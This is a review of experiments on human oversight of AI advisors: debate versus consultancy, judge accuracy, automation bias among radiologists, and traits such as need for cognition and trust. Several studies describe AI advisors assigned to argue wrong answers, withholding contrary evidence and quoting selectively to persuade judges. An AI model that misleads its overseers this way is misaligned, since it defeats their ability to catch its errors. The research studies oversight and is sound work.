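Some judges did much better than others. The two best were right in all 36 human debates they judged, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90 per cent of the time. If all judges had the same 84 per cent chance of being right, a given pair would have about a 1 in 500 chance of getting all 36 right. That figure understates the role of luck, because Michael and colleagues picked out the best pair after seeing the results.

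Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also used human judges and questions about stories, but their advisors were AI models. They picked 21 judges for how well they agreed with other annotators and explained their answers. Across 953 judgements, the judges were wrong in 12 per cent of debates and 22 per cent of consultancies, which have a single advisor. Accuracy varied a great deal from judge to judge in consultancies where the advisor was wrong, but little in debates or in consultancies where the advisor was right.

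An overseer has to deal with a single persuasive advisor arguing for a wrong answer, so this is some evidence that the choice of overseer matters. But each judge met only about eleven such advisors, so few that luck alone would produce a wide spread in results.

Khan and colleagues traced 74 per cent of the mistakes in consultancies to judges who couldn't get the key evidence out of the advisor. The advisor quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that disproved it. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and received none couldn't tell whether it didn't exist or the advisor was withholding it.

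In debates, judges who could question the advisors were exactly as accurate as judges who only read a finished transcript. In a small experiment in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025), an AI judge was easier to manipulate when it exchanged messages with a single advisor than when it read one argument from that advisor. People may react differently, but an overseer shouldn't assume that a longer conversation is a better check.

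A debate relieves the judge of some of this work because the opposing advisor has a reason to produce the missing evidence, but it also makes the judge depend on that advisor. In both studies, the most common cause of a wrong verdict in a debate was that the advisor with the right answer used its evidence badly.

### Debate studies from 2025 and 2026

The judges in the story experiments lacked information, not ability, and had no prior opinions about the stories. Later studies used real-world topics that people already had views on.

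Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. The advisors were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. The judges' accuracy started at between 61 and 63 per cent, and was 70 per cent after a debate and 60 per cent after a consultancy.

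Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people with a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, on little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent. Questioning a single consultant barely changed accuracy, which was 51 per cent before and 49 after. Combining the verdicts of several people who had read the same debate, with more weight for the more confident, gave 65 per cent accuracy. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy further.

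All the judges in this table were people.

| Study | Advisors | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

Apart from the early GPT-4 experiment, debate comes out about ten points ahead each time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that this comparison shows only that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half of the time. They also note that a judge who believed whatever an honest, capable model chose to argue would score higher than judges under most oversight methods, while providing no oversight.

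Whether judges do better than deference, or always accepting the consultant's answer, depends on how often the consultant is right. Rahman's session counts imply that judges rejected about 37 per cent of the consultant's wrong answers and 16 per cent of its right ones, almost the same rates as in the GPT-3.5 study. Rahman's consultant was right only half of the time, so the judges were ten percentage points more accurate than deference. If it had been right 75 per cent of the time, the same rates would have made the judges about 72 per cent accurate, which is worse than deference.

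In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which people judging a modern frontier model did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it chooses. The consultants in Carro and colleagues' study also argued for assigned answers, so that study doesn't settle the question.

In the COVID-19 study, sceptics may have been better overseers of the consultant than people with mainstream views. By the same counts, they rejected 47 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 29 per cent for the mainstream group. They rejected only slightly more of its right answers (18 per cent against 14), so they seem to have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and not just more doubtful. But each group had only 34 people, and someone who distrusts official advice about COVID-19 may not be especially good at checking a contract.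 In debates, the two groups were about equally accurate.

AI judges gain less reliably from debate. Carro and colleagues also tested several models as judges, and the results ranged from significant improvements to declines. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested only AI judges, using programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, and a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. This helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism as testimony rather than checking it.

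In the three successful pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting noticeably more correct ones. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. Whether human judges would respond the same way is unknown, but the method is easy to try. An overseer can ask a second model to criticise an answer, then check each fault it claims to find.

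### How much depends on the person

In the GPT-3.5 study, the people who caught errors by questioning asked about the same matter in several ways, noticed when the replies were inconsistent, and drew their own conclusions from them. In the story debates, many mistakes came from impatience. Michael and colleagues found that in a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing sides, before either advisor could respond. In 38 per cent, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest advisor. Successful judges presumably did these things less often, but the researchers examined only the wrong verdicts.

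These behaviours aren't necessarily lasting traits. The tutorial in the GPT-3.5 study taught every participant to cross-examine the model, so the successful ones hadn't all come up with the tactic themselves. Each participant also saw only one wrong initial answer. Someone who caught it may have been skilled, or may have drawn a question on which GPT-3.5 happened to give inconsistent answers, and the study can't distinguish these explanations. Scores on reasoning tests were at best weakly related to accuracy. Michael and colleagues point out that a rule could prevent much of the impatience by making judges wait one more round after the first or after a change of mind.

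*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that oversight of very capable systems will depend less on the judge's scrutiny than on the design of the procedure. It proposes having the advisors work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. Someone would still have to verify those points correctly, but more people could probably do it.

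Recchia and colleagues tested whether a successful overseer's method would work without the overseer. They showed GPT-3.5 a conversation from each participant in the first study and told it to imitate that person's strategy on 72 new questions. One participant's conversations raised its accuracy from 75 to nearly 85 per cent, the best result of all. These conversations were unusually long, and the researchers think they mostly prompted the model to reconsider its answers. If so, the participant's method improved GPT-3.5's answers, which is useful but different from recognising its errors.

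The clearest sign of individual differences comes from ten people whom Recchia and colleagues recruited separately for the second study. They answered the same questions using web searches, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73 per cent, about the same as the freelancers who had seen GPT-4's answers. But two of the ten scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, while two others scored 50 and 58 per cent.

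If people of equal ability each answered 48 questions, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, or somewhat less if some questions were harder than others. Among the ten who worked alone, the standard deviation was 12 points, so they almost certainly differed in ability. Among the freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers, it was between 4 and 6 points, so there is little sign of any difference between them.

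Perhaps the freelancers were more alike, since people weren't assigned to the group of ten at random. But most of the freelancers may also have deferred to GPT-4, which would pull both good and bad researchers towards 75 per cent. If so, an organisation that shows good researchers the model's answer first will lose much of the benefit of their skill. Having them research each question before they see the answer might preserve that benefit, though a group of ten is weak evidence for reorganising the work.

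## What domain skill predicts

Domain skill, meaning how well a person does the task alone, might predict two different things about an overseer: how accurate she is with the advisor's help, and how much that help improves her accuracy. Suppose an AI system is right 90 per cent of the time. A trainee scores 60 per cent alone and 85 per cent with the system, while a specialist scores 88 per cent alone and 93 per cent with it. The trainee benefits more, gaining 25 points to the specialist's 5. But a hospital should choose the specialist to oversee the system, because the trainee would score 90 per cent instead of 85 if she accepted every answer.

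### The study of 140 radiologists

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked at both outcomes in *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists*. In their study, 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patient cases and gave the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings, such as pneumonia or a broken rib. They saw an AI system's probabilities for some readings but not others. A radiologist's error was the distance between their probability and the reference probability for that case, and their gain was their average error without the AI minus their average error with it.

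The gains ranged from −1.3 to 1.4 points, so the AI made some radiologists worse. For comparison, average errors without the AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Noise explains only part of the spread in gains. After adjusting for chance, Yu and colleagues found that the half who benefited most gained 0.47 points on average, while the other half lost 0.36.

Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools didn't predict which radiologists would gain more from AI. When the researchers combined all three, the radiologists they expected to gain more gained 0.07 points and the others gained 0.09. Skill without the AI didn't reliably predict the gain either, once the researchers measured skill and gain on separate cases. If they had used the same cases for both, an unlucky run of unaided readings could have looked like a benefit from AI.

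Skill predicted accuracy with the AI. When using the AI, the radiologists who were best without it had an average error of about 8 points, compared with about 15 for those who were worst. The relationship also held for 12 of the 15 findings when analyzed separately.

These results are consistent, because a gain unrelated to skill shifts good and bad radiologists by the same amount on average, which preserves their ranking. If everyone had copied the AI, they would all have ended with the AI's error, the weakest would have gained most, and skill would not have predicted the final result. The stable ranking therefore shows that the radiologists still relied heavily on their own readings. If the advisor were far better than any of them, the same stability would be a sign that they were wasting its advice.

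The AI's accuracy mattered more than anything about the radiologists. On average, they improved by 0.7 points when its probability was within 20 points of the reference and got worse by 17 when it was off by more than 80. Errors that large were rare enough to change the overall average by less than 0.04 points, so a radiologist who was unusually good at resisting them would barely differ from the others in these figures. The AI also showed only probabilities, without explanations, and radiologists may respond differently to a current model that gives reasons for its answer.

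### Two more null results

Jones and colleagues asked the people in their persuasion experiments to rate their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who rated themselves higher were more confident and more often correct before they talked to the advisor, but they were no harder to persuade, and in probability they were, if anything, slightly easier to persuade.

Only 3 per cent of the ratings were "advanced", so the comparison was mostly between beginners and people who knew a little more. Resistance to persuasion is also an ambiguous measure, because an expert who gives in to true arguments and resists false ones could have the same overall score as a novice who gives in at random.

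Knowledge may still protect people, because someone who knows the subject can more easily be both sure and right. The advantage that true answers had with confident participants came almost entirely from those who started out right. Their estimated chance of being talked out of the right answer was 82 per cent if they were 50 per cent confident and 60 per cent if they were 90 per cent confident. Confidence made much less difference to those who started out wrong.

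In their second study, Recchia and colleagues asked the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers whether they had professional experience in medicine or in law, and whether they had ever learned a constructed language. None of the three yes-or-no answers predicted performance. But of 116 people, including the ten who worked without GPT-4, only 16 had medical experience, 10 had legal experience and 3 had learned a constructed language. Medical and law students counted as having professional experience.

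The analysis could also easily have missed a real benefit of expertise. It estimated one effect of medical experience across all the questions, so the questions on law and Lojban would dilute any advantage a doctor had on surgery. And it measured how much probability people gave to right answers before and after their research, not how often they caught GPT-4's mistakes.

### Knowing things the model doesn't

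*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the most encouraging early experiment on human oversight of language models. It follows Cotra's sandwiching proposal, in which researchers choose a task where a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model, and the experts only mark the results. Bowman and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they could mark the results without experts.

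One task was answering multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that ranges from school subjects to professional exams. The other was answering questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the story. Five people worked on each task, with and without an early Anthropic chatbot.

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
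| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Excluded participant, alone | 84% | 89% |

People working with the model beat its best score by about ten points on both tasks. But the first and fourth rows cover only four of the five people. On each task, Bowman and colleagues left out one participant who did too well alone, since the design requires overseers who lack something the model has. They couldn't fully rule out cheating, but thought one excluded person was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. If they were right, on both tasks one skilled person working alone beat the combined vote of four people who had the model's help (78 and 86 per cent). Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which an overseer in real use usually wouldn't.

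Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. The gap was wider in a replication (3.6 against 5.8). The story questions showed no such pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that, on the exam questions, participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. Conversation length is indirect evidence for this, because people probably ask more about hard questions whatever their strategy.

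A rough calculation shows that participants could have reached their scores without any ability to judge the model's answers, by accepting them whenever they didn't know the answer themselves. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. If she scores 57 per cent alone, k is about 0.43. If she then accepts the model's answer on every question she doesn't know, she will score between 76 and 80 per cent, depending on how well she prompts the model. The participants scored 75 per cent. For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72 to 77 per cent, and they scored 77. The calculation generously assumes that people can always tell which answers they know, and that the model does equally well on the questions they can't answer.

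The benefit of this strategy over deference is the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. If the two are unrelated, and the model is right with probability p, then

gain over deference = k × (1 − p)

If k is 0.43, the gain is 18 percentage points for a model that is right 57 per cent of the time, 2 points at 95 per cent and 0.4 points at 99 per cent. A specialist who knows 90 per cent of the answers would add 4.5 points to the accuracy of the model that is right 95 per cent of the time. She would be catching nine tenths of its errors, which could be well worth her salary if the errors are costly.

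A specialist can catch a model's mistakes only as long as they are unrelated to what she knows. If the model improves by learning what specialists already know, its remaining errors will be ones that specialists also make, so the share she catches will fall along with the number of errors. This is why Recchia and colleagues expect the human advantage in Bowman's experiment to shrink.

Evidence from other tasks supports the same conclusion. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The meta-analysis compares experiments rather than individuals, but it suggests that an overseer's skill matters mostly relative to the advisor's.

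### Experts who discount good advice

An expert with useful knowledge may still lose more by ignoring the advisor than she gains by correcting it, as the professional forecasters in Logg, Minson and Moore's study did when they discounted an algorithm's advice.

A more accurate judge is right to give advice less weight. In the example where the typical error is 30 for the judge and 10 for the advisor, the best weight on the advice is 0.9, but for a specialist with the same advisor and a typical error of 15, it is only about 0.7. The forecasters' mistake was to give advice less weight than their own accuracy justified.

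Wolczynski and colleagues describe similar findings from radiology. In 2021, Jussupow and colleagues found that experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while wrong advice misled novices more easily. Lebovitz and colleagues studied three radiology departments using AI tools. In two of them, radiologists found it so demanding to reconcile the AI's results with their own that they stopped considering the AI's results. These radiologists were no longer overseeing the AI, even though they might have been able to spot its errors.

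Wolczynski and colleagues attribute experts' resistance mainly to confidence in their own competence. Competence helps an overseer tell wrong answers from right ones, but confidence makes her more willing to override the AI. The two often go together, so an organisation that selects for seniority may well get both.

### Experts who catch what novices miss

Most of the evidence that experts resist wrong advice comes from medicine. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast imaging cases. Each case paired a written report, which ChatGPT-4 Turbo produced and two radiologists corrected, with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Half of the estimates residents saw were deliberately wrong. Ten residents were in their first three years of training, and the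 other ten were more advanced and had completed a breast imaging rotation.

Wrong estimates reduced how often early-stage residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, from 77 to 45 per cent of cases. The rate for advanced residents barely changed, from 91 to 89 per cent. Advanced residents also recognised the bad estimates, rating their confidence in them at a median of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for early-stage residents.

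An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found that experience gave weaker protection against wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

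An overseer also has to accept right advice, and rearranging the condition for beating deference shows how accurate an AI can be before she makes it worse. If she is correct with probability R when the AI is right and with probability W when it is wrong, the limit is

W ÷ (1 − R + W)

The last column of the table gives this limit for each group.

| Readers | Correct when AI is right | Correct when AI is wrong | Better than deference if AI's accuracy is below |
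|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents, written reports | 77% | 45% | 67% |
| Advanced residents, written reports | 91% | 89% | 91% |
| Inexperienced readers, mammograms | 80% | 20% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced readers, mammograms | 81% | 25% | 57% |
| Very experienced readers, mammograms | 82% | 46% | 72% |

Experience raises the limit a great deal in both experiments. But even the advanced residents, whom wrong advice barely affected, would lower the accuracy of an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, because in their experiment they got about one case in eleven wrong when the AI's estimate was right. These limits are only rough, because readers would probably override a more reliable AI less often, and its errors would be harder to see than those in that experiment, where the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points.

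Professional training doesn't guarantee protection against bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o about six fictitious cases, which about 70 per cent did. Physicians whose version of GPT-4o gave advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version gave sound advice.

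The studies measured different things, which may explain why experience helped in the breast imaging experiments but made no difference in the chest X-ray study. The breast imaging experiments included many deliberately wrong answers and measured how readers did on those. In the chest X-ray study, Yu and colleagues averaged over thousands of readings in which the AI was usually close to right. Their participants were also all radiologists, half of them with more than six years' experience, whereas the sharpest contrast among the residents was between those who had trained in breast imaging and those who hadn't. Perhaps the step from novice to competent matters most, and further years add little. The mammogram results count against this, since very experienced readers did much better than moderately experienced ones.

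### Producing answers and checking them

Researchers usually measure domain skill by asking people to produce answers, but an overseer mostly has to check them, which is a different ability. Recchia and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues on AI models that can write a correct program but often fail to show that a subtly incorrect one is wrong. People can have the opposite pattern. For example, someone with a dictionary may be able to pick the right Lojban translation but not write it themselves.

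Good results with a reliable AI can hide a lack of either ability. In the cancer cases, when the AI's estimate was right, early-stage residents chose the right next step 92 per cent of the time and advanced residents 88 per cent, so an observer would have had no reason to prefer the advanced residents. But the early-stage residents had put the case in the right diagnostic category only 44 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the advanced residents. When the estimate was wrong, the early-stage residents chose the right next step 48 per cent of the time and the advanced residents 96 per cent. The gap is large, though each of these figures rests on only 25 decisions.

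Knowing the answer can also look like skill in checking. Engels and colleagues found that more capable AI judges reached better verdicts when two models debated a question. Recchia and colleagues point out that those judges may have known more of the answers. If so, the result is weak evidence of how well they evaluated the arguments.

Studies of experts at work give some idea of the knowledge people use to check answers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), domain experts tested a system that answers questions about research papers. One noticed that an answer was illogical because the system hadn't accounted for two states being mutually exclusive. Knowing that two things can't both be true is often enough to reject an answer, even for someone who couldn't have written a better one. Another expert went back to the paper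 to see whether the system had drawn on the right sections. Some worried that believable fabrications would mislead readers, particularly the general public.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), which deals with beginners who use chatbots for machine learning problems, cites earlier findings that novices often can't ask good questions, pick out the relevant results or verify the model's answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to check. Expertise may therefore help partly by making checks easier, so that the overseer does them.

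How much domain skill an overseer needs depends on the check. In Bowman and colleagues' story task, participants asked the model for a quotation and then searched for it in the text, which takes care but no expertise. But deciding whether a legal rule applies to an unusual set of facts takes legal judgement, and a patient layperson may still get it wrong. Domain skill is necessary for checks of that kind, but it isn't sufficient if the expert overrides good advice too readily or would make the model's remaining errors herself.

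None of these experiments measured both how well people produce answers and how well the same people check them, so nobody knows how closely the two skills are correlated. Until someone measures this, an organisation shouldn't reject a specialist merely because the model now outscores her on exams. She may still be able to recognise faulty answers, which the organisation can test by showing her some.

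## Thinking dispositions, reasoning ability and trust

In the persuasion experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable were as easily persuaded to change their answers as people who didn't. The researchers concluded that a willingness to think carefully about an argument might protect people better than expertise. An organisation could test for this willingness in a few minutes, and for reasoning ability, open-mindedness and trust in machines, even in people who know nothing about the subject.

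A trait such as reasoning ability or trust might help an overseer tell right answers from wrong ones, or it might only change how readily she rejects answers. Most studies have measured how often people follow advice or how often they resist bad advice, and neither measure can separate the two effects.

### Need for cognition

Need for cognition is a disposition to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. In questionnaires that measure it, people rate how well statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" describe them. An overseer who enjoys thinking should be more willing to work through a long explanation and consider an alternative, even when it would be easier to accept the answer she was given.

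In their first three experiments, Jones and colleagues gave students a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion. Of its ten subscales, need for cognition was the most clearly linked to the results. Across the pooled experiments, the advisor was 3.9 percentage points less likely to persuade a student for each additional standard deviation of need for cognition. The evidence for this is borderline. The questionnaire as a whole predicted little in any single experiment, and correcting for the ten subscales raised the p-value from 0.005 to 0.054, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The evidence linking need for cognition to changes in confidence was stronger (p = 0.009 after correction).

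An overseer who resists persuasion may still be unable to tell right advice from wrong. The 3.9 points are an average over true and false arguments. Suppose an advisor disagrees with an overseer on 100 questions and is right on 75 of them. If a higher need for cognition makes her 3.9 points less likely to switch whether the advisor is right or wrong, she will miss about three right answers and avoid about one wrong answer, a net loss of about two. If the trait instead protects only against false arguments, and half of the arguments in the data were false, she will be 7.8 points less likely to accept wrong advice, a net gain of about two. With an advisor that is right on 95 of the 100 questions, the possible loss grows to 3.5 answers and the possible gain shrinks to 0.4.

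Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning problems and an AI assistant they could consult, with errors planted in some of its answers. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people were right about 46 per cent of the time without the assistant, 71 per cent when it was accurate and 31 per cent when it was faulty. Nave told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that people using a calculator still direct the reasoning, whereas in "cognitive surrender" they adopt the AI's decision as their own without noticing that they have handed it over. People with a higher need for cognition surrendered less and rejected more of the faulty answers.

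This is better evidence than a general resistance to persuasion would be, because it concerns answers known to be wrong. But people who enjoy thinking may also have rejected more of the right answers. The assistant was also a weak advisor. It was wrong half the time, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*, so accepting all of its answers would have been barely better than working alone, and people had little to lose by thinking for themselves.

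Other evidence on need for cognition is mixed. The review *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people low in the trait relied on AI too much. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), the trait did not predict whether people used AI for a task (p = 0.50), but a favourable attitude to AI did. These results are compatible, since someone who enjoys thinking may consult an AI as often as anyone else but examine its answers more closely.

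### Reasoning ability

Recchia and colleagues gave the 192 people who questioned GPT-3.5 four reasoning tests after the main task. One measured numeracy, or skill with numbers and probabilities. A typical item asks how many times a fair die will come up even in 1,000 rolls. Another used syllogisms, in which people decide whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For example, if all flowers need water and roses need water, it doesn't follow that roses are flowers, even though they are. This is similar to an overseer's job, because she also has to notice when a believable conclusion rests on a bad argument.

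A third test was a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to question the first answer that comes to mind. A typical question is what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. The answer is second, but many people think it is first. People who catch such mistakes in their own thinking might also be slower to accept a fluent wrong answer from a model.

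Accuracy on the main task correlated with numeracy at 0.25 and with syllogistic reasoning at 0.15. It did not correlate significantly with cognitive reflection or the fourth test. In the full regression models, which also accounted for question topic and other factors, neither numeracy nor cognitive reflection predicted any of the outcomes. In simpler follow-up models, neither numeracy nor syllogistic reasoning predicted any outcome.

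A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variance in people's scores. But each participant answered just four questions, so luck strongly affected the scores. If people's true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, even a perfect test of oversight ability would have correlated with these scores at only about 0.4. The real link with numeracy could therefore be stronger than the measured correlation.

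Even a strong link wouldn't show that numerate people were better at spotting errors. Participants as a group did slightly worse than they would have by always following the advisor, so numerate people may just have understood better that an advisor who is right three times out of four is usually worth following. Careless participants would also have done badly on both the numeracy test and the main task, which could produce a correlation by itself.

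Introzzi's Milan thesis, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, comes closer to separating good judgement about advice from a general willingness to take it. Introzzi had 82 people make a long series of estimates with advice from two computer agents, one of which was always more accurate than the participant. Introzzi scored participants on how close the weight they gave each piece of advice was to the weight an ideal decision-maker would have given it.

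These scores correlated at 0.23 with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which Introzzi measured by having people find the missing piece in a pattern of shapes. With 82 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.43. The link remained after Introzzi adjusted for how much each person underweighted advice on average, which suggests that intelligent people were better at judging when to listen and didn't just listen more. But the analysis did not adjust for how accurate people were without advice, so some of the link may come from being good at the task. Cognitive reflection had no direct link with the scores, though people who did well on it were less overconfident.

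Intelligence mattered less when the advisor was better. In the first of the two experiments, Introzzi split 44 participants into high and low scorers on the puzzles. With the agent that had no advantage over them, high scorers reached a final accuracy of 0.50 and low scorers 0.38. With the superior agent, high scorers reached 0.56 and low scorers 0.54. The superior agent's advice made up for most of what the low scorers lacked. An organisation that picks clever people to work with a strong advisor may therefore get less benefit than their unaided performance suggests.

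Shaw and Nave also found that people with higher fluid intelligence resisted faulty answers more. The task consisted of reasoning problems, so these people could presumably solve more of them on their own. Reasoning ability was a domain skill here, and the result may not carry over to a question about surgery or Lojban.

### Actively open-minded thinking

Actively open-minded thinking is a disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and to change one's mind when that evidence is good. Researchers measure it by asking how much people agree with statements such as "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs." The trait seems ideal for an overseer, who must be willing both to give up her own opinion and to look for reasons the model could be wrong.

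The best evidence that actively open-minded thinking helps comes from research on forecasting. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (2013), Haran, Ritov and Mellers asked people to estimate uncertain quantities and let some of them decide how much information to collect first. Actively open-minded people made better estimates, mainly because they collected more information. Need for cognition did not predict performance.

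Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues then studied 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts of world events over two years. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), they report that open-minded forecasters were more accurate, but the correlation was only about 0.1. How often people updated their forecasts predicted accuracy much better, with a correlation of about 0.5. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), by Atanasov, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, found that the most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts, and that frequent revisers were more open-minded.

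Some of these habits may not suit an overseer. Small revisions work well for a forecaster following news that arrives gradually, but someone with a much stronger advisor often needs to abandon her first answer all at once. Unlike news events, an AI advisor may also have learned to argue persuasively, so a person who prides herself on yielding to a good argument could be easier to mislead when the advisor is wrong. Looking for contrary evidence would protect her only if she did it for the advisor's answer as well as her own.

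Introzzi's thesis, a rare test of actively open-minded thinking with artificial advisors, found that the trait had no significant effect on how well people weighted advice. A study with 82 participants would usually miss a correlation of 0.1, the size found among forecasters, so this result can't rule out a small benefit. The experiment also couldn't detect any benefit that open-minded people get from gathering more information, because the advisors gave estimates without reasons and participants couldn't look anything up.

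### Passing decisions to others

People also differ in how they cope with decisions. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured these differences with a questionnaire that distinguishes several styles. Vigilant people gather and weigh information before deciding ("I consider how best to carry out the decision"). Buckpassers leave decisions to others ("I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me"). Hypervigilant people decide hurriedly and anxiously.

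The 810 volunteers judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. For each one, they could answer alone, look at ChatGPT's verdict, or look at the verdict and then a short explanation. People who scored high on buckpassing looked at the verdict 33 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those who scored low. The link was only marginally significant (p = 0.06) after Mei and colleagues controlled for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI. Buckpassers also said they had relied on the AI more.

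Among people who opened an explanation, buckpassers spent less time on it and vigilant people spent more, but one standard deviation of either trait changed the time by only about 1.2 seconds, from an average of 14. Hypervigilance had no significant effect on any of these measures. The styles did not differ significantly in accuracy either. High buckpassers were right on 68 per cent of statements and low buckpassers on 71 per cent.

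Buckpassing would probably be a better policy with a stronger advisor. The AI in this study was right on six statements out of ten, while participants got about 70 per cent right overall, so the human was usually better informed. When the AI was wrong, people who looked at its verdict were right 23 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for those who didn't look. When it was right, the figures were 90 and 84 per cent. If looking caused these differences, it would improve accuracy overall with an AI that is right more than 85 per cent of the time. This figure is rough, because people probably looked when they were unsure. Letting a better informed advisor decide is a good policy, although an overseer who always does so adds nothing to the advisor's verdicts.

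Vigilance is a more promising trait for catching errors, but reading for longer helps only if people use the time to check something. Mei and colleagues didn't find that longer reading made people more accurate. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers researched every question and still did no better than they would have by deferring to the AI.

### Trust and complacency

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. Some trust comes from the situation or from experience with a particular system. Some also comes from a person's general tendency to trust, called trust propensity, which questionnaires measure with statements such as "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to."

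How much people trust a model can differ from how much they rely on it. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the students who still followed the unhelpful model 61 per cent of the time later gave its reliability an average rating of only 2.5 out of 7.

Even so, general trust predicts behaviour in some studies. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more followed more of its faulty answers. In a commentary on the study, Shimabukuro (2026) reports that each standard deviation of trust was associated with 64 per cent less resistance to faulty answers. If that figure refers to odds, and an average person overrides 20 per cent of faulty answers, someone one standard deviation more trusting would override about 8 per cent. Shimabukuro also reports that the situation mattered, as paying people for right answers raised the override rate on faulty answers from 20 to 42 per cent.

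In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in an AI system followed its recommendations more (a correlation of 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (−0.29). Trust may lower an overseer's discrimination as well as move her threshold, because she may stop looking at the evidence that would have shown her the model's errors. But the link between trust and evidence use could also arise because people who studied the evidence found reasons to trust the system less.

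Other studies found no such link. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people who thought AI more capable asked for its advice more often, but didn't rely on it significantly more once they had it. Age, gender, education and employment didn't predict reliance either. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), general trust in AI didn't predict whether people reversed a judgement after reading a model's counterarguments. Trust may matter less when people have an argument to consider than when they accept an answer without examining it.

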